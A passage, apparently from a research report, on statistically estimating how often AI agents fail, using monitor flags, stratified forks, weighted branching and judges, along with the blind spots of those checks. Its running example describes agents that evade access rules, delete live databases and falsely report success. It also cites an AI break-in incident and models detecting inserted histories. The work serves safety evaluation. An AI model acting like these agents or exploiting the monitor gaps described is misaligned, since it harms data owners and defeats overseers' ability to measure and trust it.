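| Dataset and error rate | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
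| Proprietary, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

Combining scores with strata is most useful as protection against poor scores. On the breast cancer data, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random. When the scores were good, adding strata sometimes made the results worse. On a second set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, scores alone reached 3.44 and the combination only 2.20. An adaptive method that revised its sampling probabilities after each batch of labels did better still on MNIST, reaching 10.31 with 100 labels.

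The proprietary dataset has nearly the same error rate as the running example, but forks can't match the sixfold gain on that dataset because whether a fork fails depends partly on chance. Even a monitor that sorted the running example's states perfectly into their three kinds would reach only 0.049 points with 6,000 forks, an efficiency of 2.7. The published results were also selected from a larger grid of strata and powers, and an evaluator without labels can't know in advance which setting will work best.

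### Audits of the unflagged remainder

Many official counts cover only flagged cases. Since 2020, Sweden's national hate crime statistics have come from the police reports that officers flag. Police file about 1.5 million reports a year. In 2022 officers flagged 4,800, and experts confirmed 56% of them. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, point out that nobody knows how many hate crimes are among the unflagged reports, so the flagged reports alone can't give an unbiased estimate of the total. They propose using a classifier to split all the reports into predicted hate crimes and the rest, then having experts read a sample from each group, with most of the sample coming from the predicted hate crimes.

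Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, did a similar audit of 5,018,079 police descriptions of Texas car crashes to find those involving a pregnant person. A keyword search flagged 6,840 descriptions. A language model read all the flagged descriptions and confirmed 5,333. The same model then read 499,306 randomly chosen unflagged descriptions and marked 45 as positive. People checked 42 of these and found that 14 were real. Since the sample covered about a tenth of the unflagged descriptions, Rafe and Das estimated that the search had missed about 148 cases, or 2.7% of a total of 5,467.

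Nearly all of the model's positives among the flagged descriptions were correct, but two-thirds of its positives in the remainder were false, mainly because real cases were so rare there. Evaluators who fork unflagged states should expect the same problem with the model that judges their forks. If it wrongly marks 1 in 200 harmless forks as failures, the 5,404 unflagged forks in the best split will produce about 27 false failures and 13 real ones. Someone should therefore read the transcript of every apparent failure in that stratum, which is feasible with only about 40 to read.

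A judge can also miss real failures, and these are harder to find. To look for missed pregnancies, people read 1,446 descriptions that the model had marked negative, concentrating on those it had come closest to marking positive. None clearly described a pregnancy. Even so, among the descriptions where the model was at all uncertain, the upper limit on missed cases was about 133 statewide, nearly as many as the 148 it had found.

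The audit made little difference to the Texas total because the keyword search caught 97% of the cases. Police officers who mention a pregnancy nearly always use a form of the word "pregnant". There is no comparable word for an agent that has confused a live database with a test copy, and in the running example the unflagged states contain more than half of the failures.

### Using logged endings instead of forks

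Every unflagged state already has one continuation in the log. It is as good as a fresh fork if the evaluators draw unflagged runs at random and the monitor raised its flags without access to how the runs ended. Checking an ending usually takes far fewer resources than running the agent. If the evaluators fork each of the 1,830 flagged states once and check 20,000 logged endings of unflagged runs, the standard error is 0.036 points, about half that of the best design with 6,000 forks.

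Logged endings can replace forks only if they came from the same agent, with the same instructions and tools. Endings from last month's model can't show how often a new model will fail.

The runs must also have continued without interruption. If an operator stopped a run because it looked dangerous, its log contains no failure, but the agent might have failed if left alone. People and automatic safeguards tend to stop flagged runs, which is a good reason to treat those runs differently. Forks can show how the stopped runs would have continued, while the log already contains the endings of the rest.

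A failure must also be visible to be counted. An agent that deletes a live database, believing it is a test copy, may report success, and the log may contain nothing that contradicts the report. If half of the failures from unflagged but dangerous states are invisible in the log, the estimated overall rate falls from 0.398% to 0.35%. Checking the database itself would catch such failures if someone had saved a record of its condition.

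### Waymo's simulations of driver takeovers

Self-driving car companies faced the problem of interrupted runs before AI agents were common. During testing, a trained operator takes over when a crash seems possible. The crash record therefore leaves out the crashes that the operator prevented.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, combined logged outcomes with simulated ones. They covered more than 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all in 2019 with an operator on board. When no one took over from the software, they counted what actually happened. For each takeover, they simulated the next few seconds as if the software had stayed in control, starting from the car's recorded position and speed. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they replaced that path with a model of how a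 person would probably have reacted.

The cars had 20 actual contacts with other road users or objects, including very minor ones. According to the simulations, another 27 contacts would have happened without a takeover, so counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the 47. Of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag deployed or would have been expected to, five were simulated.

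For each simulation, Waymo used the software version that had been driving the car at the time of the takeover. Schwall and colleagues explain that results from the newest version could mislead, because engineers had improved it using lessons from the same takeovers. Testing a repaired agent on the failures that prompted the repair would give it a similar advantage.

The study simulated each takeover once, with models that always responded the same way to the same situation. Each takeover therefore counted as either a contact or no contact, even when the outcome would have depended on another driver's attention. Counting small chances of contact as zero could leave out many contacts in total. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, and 27 did, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If the ones counted as safe had a 0.1% chance of contact on average, they would add about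 27 or more expected contacts. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes in future, which would turn each simulation into an estimate of h(s).

Waymo has since been able to count crashes directly, because its commercial cars have no operator to intervene. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crashes involving automated driving systems, describes two such studies, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, found a smaller difference in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally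 report to the police.

These rates don't show whether the 2020 simulations were accurate, because the software, the cities and the types of crash counted have all changed. Direct counting also needs a complete record of miles driven. Companies in the United States must report crashes to the federal regulator, but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

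## Letting a monitor choose branches while keeping the estimate unbiased

In the designs so far, evaluators choose states once and run every fork to its end. Many forks prove harmless early, and finishing them uses up the budget. A monitor could instead check the forks part-way, copy the ones that look dangerous and drop some of the others. If the evaluators then counted failures without weighting them, they would bring back the selection bias at every check. Weighted Ensemble sampling prevents this by giving each partial run a weight and passing the weight of every dropped run to one that is kept.

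### The Weighted Ensemble algorithm

Huber and Kim introduced the method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026. They start N responses to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeat four steps at a series of checkpoints:

1. **Propagate.** Extend every partial response to the next checkpoint by sampling from the original model, leaving its weight unchanged.
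2. **Bin.** Group the partial responses by a score, such as a monitor's rating of how dangerous they look.
3. **Resample.** Decide how many copies to take from each bin, with at least one from every bin that isn't empty. Draw them with replacement from the bin's members, in proportion to their weights.
4. **Pass on the weight.** Divide the bin's total weight equally among its copies.

After the last checkpoint, the responses run to their end. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that fail.

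### Ten partial runs and two checkpoints

Suppose the evaluators in the running example fork one openly suspicious state ten times. As before, a quarter of the agents go on to draft a command to delete the data, and four-fifths of those run it, so the chance of failure is 0.20. Suppose also that half of the agents are still looking for a way around the access rules at the first checkpoint, and that each of these has a 0.40 chance of failing. The other half have given up and will not fail.

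At the first checkpoint, five of the ten agents are still looking. The monitor flags four of them but misses the fifth, whose notes look harmless. The evaluators take eight copies from the flagged runs and two from the unflagged ones. Both copies from the unflagged runs happen to come from agents that have given up.

By the second checkpoint, four of the eight flagged copies have drafted the command and the other four have given up. The monitor flags the four drafts, and the evaluators take five copies from each bin.

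| Moment | Flagged runs | Weight of each | Unflagged runs | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, before resampling | 4 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.10 |
| First checkpoint, after resampling | 8 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Second checkpoint, before resampling | 4 | 0.05 | 6 | four at 0.05, two at 0.30 |
| Second checkpoint, after resampling | 5 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.16 |

Four of the five agents with a draft then run the command, and no other run fails. The estimate is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16.

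This is below the true 0.20 because the resampling dropped the agent that the monitor missed. That happens 69% of the time, and the estimate then averages 0.16. In 28% of cases, one of the two unflagged copies is the missed agent, with a weight of 0.30, and the estimate averages 0.28. In the remaining 3%, both copies are that agent and the estimate averages 0.40. The average across all three cases is 0.20, which matches the true value.

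### Why the estimate is unbiased for any binning rule

At any moment, the partial runs together represent a failure rate of

S = Σ w × h(s)

where w is a run's weight and h(s) is the failure chance of its current state. Extending the runs doesn't change S on average, because the failure chance at one step is the average of the failure chances one step later.

Resampling doesn't change it on average either. Suppose a bin has total weight W and the evaluators take n copies. Each copy comes from a given member with probability w/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the bin's expected contribution afterwards is

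n × (W/n) × Σ (w/W) × h(s) = Σ w × h(s)

Both n and W cancel, and the right-hand side is the bin's contribution before resampling. The final estimate is therefore unbiased for any choice of bins and any number of copies from each, as long as the copies together carry the bin's full weight. Liu and colleagues' proof covers rules that change from one checkpoint to the next, provided they use only information available at the time. A monitor that had access to a run's ending would break this condition, as it did for the first-flag rule.

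The estimate becomes biased if the evaluators discard weight. If they keep only the flagged runs at each checkpoint and count failures among the runs that remain, they find four failures in five final runs. That gives 80%, four times the true rate. If they instead keep the weights of the flagged runs but delete the unflagged runs along with their weight, the estimate after the first checkpoint averages 0.16. Repeating the experiment would never bring that average up to 0.20, because no occasional high estimate makes up for the missed agent.

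### What a poor monitor costs

Resampling adds noise when a bin mixes runs with different failure chances. The variance it adds at a checkpoint is

Σ (W²/n) × V

where the sum runs over the bins and V is the weighted variance of h(s) within a bin. In the example, all the flagged runs have the same failure chance, so they add nothing. The unflagged bin adds 0.004, a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, because one of its six members is dangerous. A monitor that had flagged all five agents would have added no noise at this step.

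The score therefore only needs to group runs with similar failure chances, not predict those chances accurately. More bins can help with this, but they also spread the copies more thinly. When every bin gets the same number of copies, doubling the number of bins helps only if it more than halves the sum of each bin's squared weight times its variance. The best division of copies follows Neyman's rule from the previous section, with the bins as strata, but it depends on the unknown failure chances. Liu and colleagues gave every bin roughly the same number of copies.

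### Adaptive multilevel splitting and apparent bias

A poor scoring function can make most experiments give estimates that are too low while a few give estimates that are far too high. The clearest evidence comes from adaptive multilevel splitting, a related method that Cérou and Guyader proposed in 2007. It starts with a set of complete runs and records the highest score each one reaches. It then drops the run with the lowest maximum and copies a surviving run up to the point just after it passes that maximum. The copy continues afresh from there, and the process repeats until every run has reached a target score. With 100 runs and one dropped per round, each round multiplies the probability estimate by 0.99, so reaching a probability of 1 in 10 billion takes about 2,300 rounds.

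Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that this estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of runs. They also tested several scores on a simulated particle that starts near one valley and occasionally crosses to another by an upper or lower route. At the lowest temperature in their main comparison, the particle had about a 6 in 100 billion chance of crossing before falling back.

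When they scored the particle by its horizontal position, the average estimate over 6 million experiments was 6.5 in 100 billion. Removing the 1,000 highest estimates lowered it to 1.0, so one experiment in 6,000 supplied more than four-fifths of the average. When they scored the particle by its distance from the start, removing the 1,000 highest lowered the average only from 6.2 to 4.8.

The difference came from the two routes. The upper route accounts for about three-quarters of all crossings, but the horizontal score usually eliminated runs on it early because the particle makes less horizontal progress there at first. Among experiments that recorded any crossing, about 1 in 2,500 found only the upper route. Those experiments gave estimates nearly 8,000 times as high as those from experiments that found only the lower route.

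Someone who runs an unbiased method only a few times will probably see estimates that are too low and agree closely with one another, which researchers call "apparent bias". The confidence interval will then be too narrow, because the rare high estimates that would widen it haven't appeared yet. In a second landscape, all the scores worked about equally well with one route. With two routes, the horizontal score became much noisier, although the probability of crossing was about the same. Bréhier and colleagues therefore blame the multiple routes rather than the rarity of the event.

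The running example also has two main routes to failure, one through openly suspicious states and the other through quietly dangerous ones. A monitor that looks for talk of evading rules will keep copying runs on the first route and dropping runs on the second. Most experiments will then include no confused-database failures, which occur on the second route, and a few will include them with very large weights.

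Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with several different scores until the confidence intervals overlap. Every score gives the right answer on average, so clearly different estimates mean there have been too few repetitions. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two monitors that both miss the less obvious dangerous states could produce similar estimates that are too low.

Estimates are still somewhat skewed when the score is perfect, meaning it equals the true chance of failure. According to an approximation in the paper, the median estimate of a 1-in-10-billion event would then be about 11% too low with 100 runs and about two-thirds too low with ten.

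Mistakes in the code can cause real bias that more repetitions won't remove. When several runs tie for the lowest maximum, the method has to drop all of them. When Bréhier and colleagues dropped only one, they estimated a probability of 3.6 in 10,000 as 1.7 in 10,000. For an event with a probability of 1.2 in 10 billion, their estimate was more than 80 times too low. Ties would be common with a monitor that rates severity in whole numbers from 0 to 4. Weighted Ensemble avoids this problem because runs with the same rating can share a bin.

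### Efficiency on language models

Liu and colleagues tested Weighted Ensemble on fixed prompts and single responses. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. Each estimate used 14,336 responses, and they repeated each method about 40 times. The table shows their results for one prompt. Efficiency is the number of responses direct sampling would need for the same precision, divided by the number Weighted Ensemble used.

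| How responses were binned | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation | Estimates of exactly zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity, then by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The reference value is 1.24 per 100,000. Apparent bias was most extreme with random bins, where nine in ten estimates were zero and the rest averaged about 20 times the reference. Binning by toxicity alone was also worse than direct sampling, because a story's opening rarely contains anything toxic even when the model is heading toward toxic text. The model's internal activity gives earlier signs of this, so the best version binned by that activity for the first few checkpoints and then switched to the toxicity score.

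That version needed about half as many responses as direct sampling, a modest gain that came from one of the better configurations. A similar configuration that used a different part of the model's activity had an efficiency of 1.01. The average estimates are also less informative than they look, because the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories among a million.

The effective sample size is especially misleading here. For the best version it was 752, which would suggest an error below 4%, but the standard deviation between repetitions was 155% of the average estimate. The formula treats the final responses as independent, although many are copies of the same few ancestors. Bréhier and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which all 20 final runs descended from two ancestors.

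Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests, using 1,024 responses per estimate. For a request about illegal goods, with a reference rate of 0.25%, the best version of Weighted Ensemble had a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, while direct sampling with as many responses would give about 0.16. For disinformation and hate, where the model complied 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, Weighted Ensemble was no more precise than direct sampling. These standard deviations come from only five repetitions, but the pattern makes sense because direct sampling finds common failures easily.

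Evaluators can also reuse the responses if they change their definition of failure. Liu and colleagues generated stories while looking for very toxic ones, then lowered the toxicity threshold. The versions that used internal activity stayed within about 2% of the new reference rate. Two importance-sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samplers had been trained to produce only the original kind of failure. Evaluators who had counted deleted data could similarly recount the same weighted runs to include leaked data.

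### Starting from logged agent states

Liu and colleagues start every response from the same prompt, so they don't need to sample starting states. Evaluators who start from logged states have to draw each one with a known probability and weight it by the inverse of that probability. The method preserves whatever failure rate those starting weights represent. If the evaluators start from only the flagged states with equal weights, the estimate will still average 9.07%, however good the monitor is at later checkpoints. Later copying can't recover dangerous states that the first draw missed, so the starting sample still has to be large.

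The evaluators must also be able to restore the agent's whole environment, not just its text, at every checkpoint. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes an equivalent method for simulated networks, which stores everything the simulator needs to restart from each new level a run reaches. The restored copies must also be separate. If two copies share a database and one deletes it, the other is no longer a fair continuation.

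Branching agents this way is practical in some settings. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies a related method to partial agent runs to improve the agents' performance, and notes that many digital environments allow parallel runs.

The estimate is unbiased only if each continuation comes from the original agent in its real environment, or a faithful copy. Parulekar and Liu used adaptive multilevel splitting on a language model's internal activity, but generated new examples from a fitted approximation of that activity. Their estimate is therefore unbiased only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Simulated tools would cause the same problem for agent runs.

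Evaluators without access to the model's internal activity would have to rely on a monitor's score, which performed worse than direct sampling in the story test. Restoring runs also takes compute. If copying a run at a checkpoint takes as much compute as continuing it to the next one, the total doubles, which would cancel nearly all of the best version's gain.

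## Bias that no correction removes

Reweighting, stratification and weighted branching all use the forks that evaluators ran to estimate what would have happened in the ones they didn't. For this to work, every state that could lead to failure needs some chance of selection, the restored copy has to behave like the original, and the judge has to recognise a failure. If any of these conditions isn't met, the estimate can be wrong even when the forks and weights look normal.

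### States with no chance of selection

If the evaluators in the running example fork only the 1,830 flagged states, no weighting can correct for the missing unflagged ones. The flagged forks show that 0.166% of all runs are flagged and then fail. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.166%, if the unflagged 98.17% never fail, to 98.3%, if they always do.

Economists call these worst-case bounds. Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated them for the first weeks of the pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, New York had tested about 1.7% of its population, close to the 1.83% of agent states that the monitor flags. Without any assumption about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points apart, and only a huge increase in testing would have narrowed them much.

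The distance between the bounds is roughly the share of states with no chance of selection, so excluding fewer states does less damage. Suppose the evaluators also fork random unflagged states, but can't restore any of the 1,000 quietly dangerous ones because nobody saved a copy of the live database. The other states contribute 298 failures per 100,000 runs, so the overall rate lies between 0.298% and 1.298%. An evaluator who assumes the missing states are like the rest will report 0.30%, with no sign that a quarter of the failures are missing. The evaluators could correct this with the logged endings, which show that about 100 of those 1,000 runs failed.

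Evaluators can guarantee coverage in advance by drawing a fixed share of their tests from ordinary use. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use this method to keep weights below a known limit in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. If a tenth of the tests come from ordinary use, no test needs a weight above 10. The guarantee covers only situations that evaluators can draw and run.

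### What zero failures can rule out

Random forks of unflagged states replace the worst case with a measured limit. If 3,000 of them show no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p of unflagged states solves

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Unflagged states could therefore still add up to about 0.1 points to the overall rate, which would lie between 0.166% and 0.264%. Lowering that remainder to 0.01 points would take about 30,000 forks without a failure. In the running example, 3,000 unflagged forks would produce about seven failures, and a clean result would occur only about once in 1,200 attempts.

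This limit assumes that the evaluators fixed the number of forks in advance. If they recalculate it after every fork and stop as soon as it looks low enough, it will be too low more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues constructed an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure, and their limit stays valid whenever testers choose to stop. That chance matters most to developers who fix each failure as they find it. The classical Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If four of the seven failures in 3,000 forks are each the only one of their type, the estimate is 4/3,000, or 0.13%.

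New types of failure can keep appearing for a long time. Li and colleagues tested their method on real coding-agent sessions, at most about a fifth of which contained a failure, and sorted the failures into 538 types. Certifying that the chance of a new type was below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average.

Even when every recorded attempt failed, the risk that an agent eventually succeeds can also be much higher over many attempts than in one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test in which a model failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, they could bound the chance of completing the whole task below 1% for up to 185 further tries if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

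### Gaps in the log and states the old model never reached

Reweighting can't correct for runs that are missing from the log. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, which an AI agent had helped find. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts only in August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Any estimate from the original 141,000 would have been based on only three incidents, regardless of the weights used.

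Anthropic found the gap because it had to compile the list again for another purpose. Evaluators can look for such gaps deliberately by comparing the log with a separate record, such as bills for model use. This matters because the missing runs may be unusually dangerous. For example, an agent that deletes files without permission might delete its own log. If the running example's log lacks another 200 runs and half of them failed, the true failure rate is 0.497% instead of 0.398%.

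Even a complete log of an old model's runs can lack states that a new model will reach. Suppose the new model is better at finding administrator passwords and, in 0.5% of its runs, has found one by the logged step, which the old model never did. If those states have a failure chance of 0.30 and replace ordinary ones, the overall failure rate rises to 0.548%. Forks from the old model's log would still give 0.398%, assuming the models are otherwise alike. Reweighting cannot correct this, because a state's weight is its frequency under the new model divided by its frequency under the old one, and the old frequency is zero.

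The evaluators have to run the new model from the start to find such states, but they don't have to wait for a failure. About 600 complete runs give a 95% chance of reaching the new kind of state, while a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 2,000. Someone then has to notice that the state is new and fork it. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated and had no intended solution within its scope, so its pre-release tests gave no warning of the misbehaviour in the incidents.

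### Reasons nobody recorded and conditions nobody restored

Estimated weights have to account for every factor that influenced which states were chosen and is also related to failure. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, simulated what happens when one of these factors is missing from the record. Each simulated patient had a heart trace, which a prediction model could read, and some had other warning signs, which it couldn't. Doctors tested patients who had a suspicious trace or other signs. Among patients with normal traces, those who got tested mostly had other signs, so many of them had a disease that doesn't show on a trace. A model trained on the tested patients learned to associate normal traces with danger.

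Schubert and colleagues measured how well the model ranked untested patients by risk, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.378, which is worse than guessing. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the trace alone, left the score at 0.378. Weighting them by the true chance, which also depended on the other signs, raised it to 0.638.

Real hospital data showed a similar reversal. Three models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on tested patients and 0.38 to 0.48 on untested ones. Untested patients have no diagnosis to predict, so Schubert and colleagues used later heart problems and deaths as a stand-in, which makes the comparison less exact than the simulation.

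The red-teamer who knew about the renamed database created the same problem. Of the 20 ordinary-looking states she picked, 15 were dangerous. A failure predictor trained on forks from those states would estimate a 7.5% failure rate for ordinary-looking states, when the real rate is 0.2%. She could prevent much of this by writing down her reason for each pick as she makes it, because nobody can reliably reconstruct those reasons from the log afterwards.

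Sometimes a fork doesn't restore the part of the state that led to the flag, like the failed permissions server in the earlier example. Knowing the exact selection probabilities doesn't help with this environment fidelity error, because a weight changes how much a fork counts, not the conditions in which it ran.

Comparing the forks with the logged endings can reveal the error if the same agent produced both and the monitor flagged runs without access to their endings. In that example, the 1,830 flagged runs should then fail about as often in the log as in the forks, but about 166 failed in the log and only about 46 would fail in the forks.

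### A monitor and a judge with the same blind spot

Stratified sampling can find failures that the monitor misses only if the judge detects them, and an agent's written reasoning can mislead both. If the judge, like the monitor, treats as true the agent's note that it is working on a test copy, it will pass every fork from a quietly dangerous state, including the 10% that delete live data. Even with perfect weights, the estimated average failure rate will then be 0.298% instead of 0.398%, and the quietly dangerous states will look safer than the ordinary ones.

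Adding more judges may not help. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a test in which 14 language models checked labels that other models had produced. All 14 missed the same 26% of the wrong labels, and all 14 caught only 2% of them. If the models had made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have had to miss 91% of the wrong labels to produce the first figure and catch 76% to produce the second. No model can do both, so the models must have found many of the same labels difficult.

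Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, proved that agreement between judges places no limit on the true failure rate if their errors can depend on one another in any way. Any pattern of verdicts could also come from judges whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. To get bounds, someone has to measure the judges' accuracy against an outside source. If w is the share of forks that the judge marks as failures, the true failure rate θ satisfies

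(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

where a is a proven minimum for the share of real failures that the judge catches, and b is a proven minimum for the share of harmless forks that it passes. A negative lower bound counts as zero, and an upper bound above 100% counts as 100%.

In the running example, a judge with this blind spot marks 0.14% of random unflagged forks as failures. If the evaluators have shown that it catches at least half of the failures among such forks, the true rate for unflagged states is at most 0.28%, which is consistent with the actual rate of 0.236%. If they can show only that it catches at least a tenth, the upper limit is 1.4%.

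The forks used to measure the judge's accuracy also need to be representative. Quietly dangerous states account for only 5 of the 166 failures from flagged states, so a judge tested on those failures would appear to catch 97% of them. Dividing by 97% gives a limit of 0.144% for unflagged states, well below the true rate. The evaluators need a person to read random unflagged forks, or a check of the database itself that doesn't rely on the agent's report.

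If the judge reports no failures, dividing by its accuracy can't recover the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality check on a food-ordering agent. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 defects in them. Since it caught none of the 23, its true catch rate could be anywhere from zero to about 13%. If that rate is zero, the standard correction becomes zero divided by zero.

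The language model behind that check recorded more possible problems than the result suggests, with notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for most of the defects, and the final check ignored its scores anyway, failing a conversation only if it crashed or broke a fixed rule. Before paying for a large human review, it is worth reading the model's notes as well as its verdict.

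Li and colleagues require that every real failure have some chance of being checked against the truth, including failures that the automatic judge has passed. In their experiment, one version of the method needed 896 such checks instead of 3,045, but had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The "true" labels also came from language models, so the experiment shows how many checks and sessions the method needs, but not whether the checks would catch failures that the judge and the labeling models both miss.

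### Histories that the model didn't write

A language model's response depends on what is in its context, so a model forked from an exact copy of its own history can't detect the restart. It may be able to if the copy contains traces of the restoration or if another model wrote the history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect text that someone has inserted as though the model had written it.

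Wang and colleagues used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the option it doesn't usually choose. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the insertion method, and never denied writing text that it had written. Models can also change course without recognising the insertion. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier answer, the closest of their methods to forking, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 28% of cases while still claiming the inserted answer as its own.

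In transcripts of an agent taking harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted histories. This is weaker evidence of recognition, because Opus 4.5 might also disown its own harmful transcripts, and Wang and colleagues had none to compare. The newer Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding runs.

Some of the clues came from the testing software. When Inspect reloaded messages from GPT-5.2, it added hidden tags, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models denied writing the text. Evaluators should therefore check the raw text that reaches the model after a restoration. They can't rely on the model to flag problems, because models that were only told to continue almost never mentioned the inserted text.

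Suppose a new model is as dangerous as the old one in its own runs, but fails a third less often when it continues the old model's openly suspicious histories. Forks from the old log then give an estimated failure rate of 0.33% instead of 0.398%, even with perfect weights. They could also overestimate the rate if the new model tends to continue misbehaviour it would never have started. To measure the effect, evaluators can let the new model produce some histories of its own, then compare how often it fails in forks from those histories and in forks from similar histories by the old model.

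### How wrong the untested part would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how large an unmeasured error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the evaluators want to claim that the overall failure rate is below a limit T. If f is the share of states with a flag and r is their failure rate, the claim is false once the failure rate of unflagged states exceeds

(T − f × r) / (1 − f)

For a limit of 1%, this is (1% − 0.166%) / 0.9817, or 0.85%. The table shows the thresholds for three claims, including the earlier claim that model B is safer than model A because it fails less often from A's flagged states.

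| Claim | What would overturn it | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails in under 1% of runs | Unflagged states fail more than 0.85% of the time | 0.24% |
| The agent fails in under 0.5% of runs | Unflagged states fail more than 0.34% of the time | 0.24% |
| Model B is safer than model A | From unflagged states, B fails over 0.07 points more often than A | 0.17 points |

The first claim is easy to support, because seven failures in 3,000 random unflagged forks put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in unflagged states at 0.44%, about half the threshold. The second claim is also true, but the evaluators would need about 9,000 such forks for an even chance of showing it. The third is false. One extra failure in every 1,400 unflagged runs is enough to cancel B's advantage on the flagged states, so a large improvement on flagged states is poor evidence that a model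 is safer overall.

The same calculation works for states that nobody can fork. If the 1,000 quietly dangerous states can't be restored and the rest of the log contributes 0.298%, those states would have to fail 70% of the time to push the overall rate above 1%, which an evaluator could reasonably dismiss. But they would have to fail only about 20% of the time to push it above 0.5%, and an evaluator couldn't reasonably dismiss that, because it is no higher than the failure rate of the openly suspicious states.

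Analysts can also assume a limit on how much the two groups differ. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* gives a formula that lets the unselected group's rate be higher or lower than the selected group's by up to a chosen factor. With a factor of 2, the overall rate in the running example would lie between 4.6% and 18%. The true rate is far outside that range, because flagged states fail 38 times as often as unflagged ones. A factor that seems generous in a medical study can be much too small for a monitor meant to separate dangerous states from safe ones.

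A similar method works when the evaluators don't know what share of states they picked. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes bounds on the mean that assume a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest selection probabilities. In one example, 847 students from Chile's Aymara minority who took a national mathematics test scored 502 on average. If the ratio was at most 9, the average for all Aymara students would have been between 410 and 591.

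The same limit applied to the red-teamer's 50 picks gives a range of 1.9% to 61% for the failure rate, which again excludes the true rate of 0.398%. She was almost 600 times as likely to pick an openly suspicious state as an ordinary one.

### Whether worst-case bounds are too wide to use

A range from 0.166% to 98.3% is too wide to help anyone decide whether to release an agent. Miratrix and colleagues consider even the bounds with a limited ratio too pessimistic in many applications, because the extreme cases imply implausible populations. They narrow the bounds by assuming, for example, that test scores are distributed symmetrically. But they note that plausible assumptions like this are less common for yes-or-no outcomes, the kind forks produce.

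Manski and Molinari narrowed their bounds by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. The infection rate in Illinois could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 51.7%, but even wide bounds can exclude a figure that people are using. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, while the bounds put the death rate among all infected people at 8.6% at most. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) assumed a limit on how selective the testing could be, and could rule out a death rate as low as that of flu fairly early.

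The corresponding assumption for forks is that unflagged states fail no more often than flagged ones. In the running example, it lowers the upper bound from 98.3% to 9.07%. The assumption is plausible when a monitor flags states that look dangerous, but not for every flagging rule. States flagged because the agent asks permission fail only 0.10% of the time, so the same assumption would put the upper bound at a quarter of the true failure rate.

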